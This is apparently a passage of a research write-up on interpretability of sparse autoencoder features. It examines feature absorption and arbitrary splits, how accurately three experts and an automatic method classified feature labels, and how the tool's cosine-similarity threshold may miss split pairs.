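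The experts started by comparing pairs of features with similar decoder directions. In one pair, feature 13143 fired on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 fired only on "state". Each feature's label was accurate for its own examples. One expert had to read the two sets of examples side by side to notice that the "sta" feature seemed to fire on every such word except "state". The expert classified the pair as an arbitrary split of one concept.

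Automatic scores would probably not have exposed this exception. A text written from the label "words that start with 'sta'" would likely contain "start" or "station" and activate the feature. The exception does little harm once someone knows about it, since "words that start with 'sta', except 'state'" is short and easy to apply. But nothing in the feature's own examples would lead a labeller to add it.

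This case resembles the absorption of "short", but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the "state" feature also writes the "sta" direction. The tool shows only eight examples of each feature when it compares two, so "state" may not be the only exception. Running the model on words such as "statement", "stay" and "stamp" would give a better description.

### How three experts classified the features

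After looking for arbitrary splits, the experts judged whether the remaining features had accurate labels. They sorted the failures into features with no coherent pattern and features whose labels missed a pattern in spelling or context. Each expert spent about two hours on the whole task. A classifier trained on the expert's decisions then classified the rest of the SAE's features, which produced these totals.

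| Class | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Arbitrary split | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Label missed a spelling pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Label missed a context pattern | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Features that the expert classified by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |

Between 45 and 51 per cent of features were classed as well explained, but the experts had placed fewer than 1 per cent of the features in a final class themselves. The similar totals are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may partly reflect the tool's default cutoff. The tool automatically rejects labels with an average score below this cutoff, and Kim and colleagues chose the default value partly to make the accepted and rejected groups roughly equal.

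To check the classifications, one of the researchers and a language model judged the 233 features that at least one expert had classified by hand. The researcher then chose a reference label for each, so these labels are one person's considered opinion rather than known answers. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

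An automatic method, which applied the tool's default cutoffs without human judgment, reached 0.36, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the three experts' sessions. But the two approaches made different mistakes. The automatic method put 58 per cent of the features with no coherent pattern in the well-explained class and identified 10 per cent of them correctly, while the experts' sessions identified 67 to 87 per cent. The automatic method did better on arbitrary splits, finding 77 per cent of them compared with 23 to 44 per cent in the experts' sessions. It finds splits by decoder similarity, not by label scores, so its success on them isn't evidence that scores detect splits.

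When Kim and colleagues combined the experts' classifications, agreement rose to 0.62. Most of the improvement came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human decisions, which by their count produced a net gain of 158 correct classifications, compared with 9 from majority voting. For individual experts, classifications made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, and those made by the classifier scored 0.23 to 0.29. At least one expert had looked at each feature in the reference set, so 0.62 doesn't indicate the accuracy for the other 16,151 features. The classifier may do better on those, because the tool selected many difficult cases to show the experts.

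Human reviewers also made the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct general label. One expert read the label "missing" for feature 10361, found few matches among the examples and marked the label for revision. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea, and accepted the label. This expert had read the labels before the examples and reversed two other decisions in the same way. The other two experts, who usually looked for a pattern in the examples first, didn't have this problem.

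### How rare are arbitrary splits?

The totals of 18 to 57 suggest that arbitrary splits affect at most 0.35 per cent of features, but the experts saw only selected pairs. By default, the tool compares two features only if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.40, and it automatically treats all other features as not split. Users can lower this threshold, but they would then have many more pairs to review.

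The toy model of absorption suggests which pairs the threshold would exclude. Suppose the general feature writes w₁ and the absorbing feature writes a combination of w₁ and a·w₂, where a is the strength of the specific concept relative to the general one. The cosine similarity between the two features is then

1/√(1 + a²).

The similarity is 0.71 when the two concepts are equally strong, but it falls below 0.40 once the specific concept is about 2.3 times as strong. For "short", the fitted value of *a* was about 4.9, which gives a similarity of 0.20. If real features behave like the toy model, the tool would have cleared that pair without showing it to anyone.

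Splits weren't especially rare among the pairs the experts did see. They classified 59, 79 and 59 pairs by hand and marked 26, 16 and 14 features as split. If each split accounts for two features, between about 10 and 22 per cent of the pairs were split. The tool selected pairs that would help train its classifier, so these percentages don't apply to similar pairs in general.

The totals are also uncertain for pairs above the threshold, because the experts found fewer than half of the reference set's splits in their sessions. Dividing the highest total, 57, by the lowest detection rate, 23 per cent, gives about 250 features, or 1.5 per cent of the SAE. Even by this generous estimate, which ignores false alarms, splits would be uncommon among features with similar directions.

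The first-letter experiments suggest a higher figure when the search doesn't depend on decoder similarity. In one Top-k SAE with about 65,000 features, each letter had about 79 absorbing features. If no feature was shared between letters, spelling alone would account for about 2,050 absorbing features, or 3 per cent of the total. That SAE came from a smaller model and was of a type particularly prone to absorption, so we can't assume the same figure for the SAE that Kim and colleagues studied.

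A more direct test would start from labels instead of decoder directions. Researchers could take a random sample of features with general labels, collect texts that fit each label but don't activate the feature, and look for other features that repeatedly activate on those texts. This would find pairs like "starts with S" and "short" even if their decoder directions had little in common.
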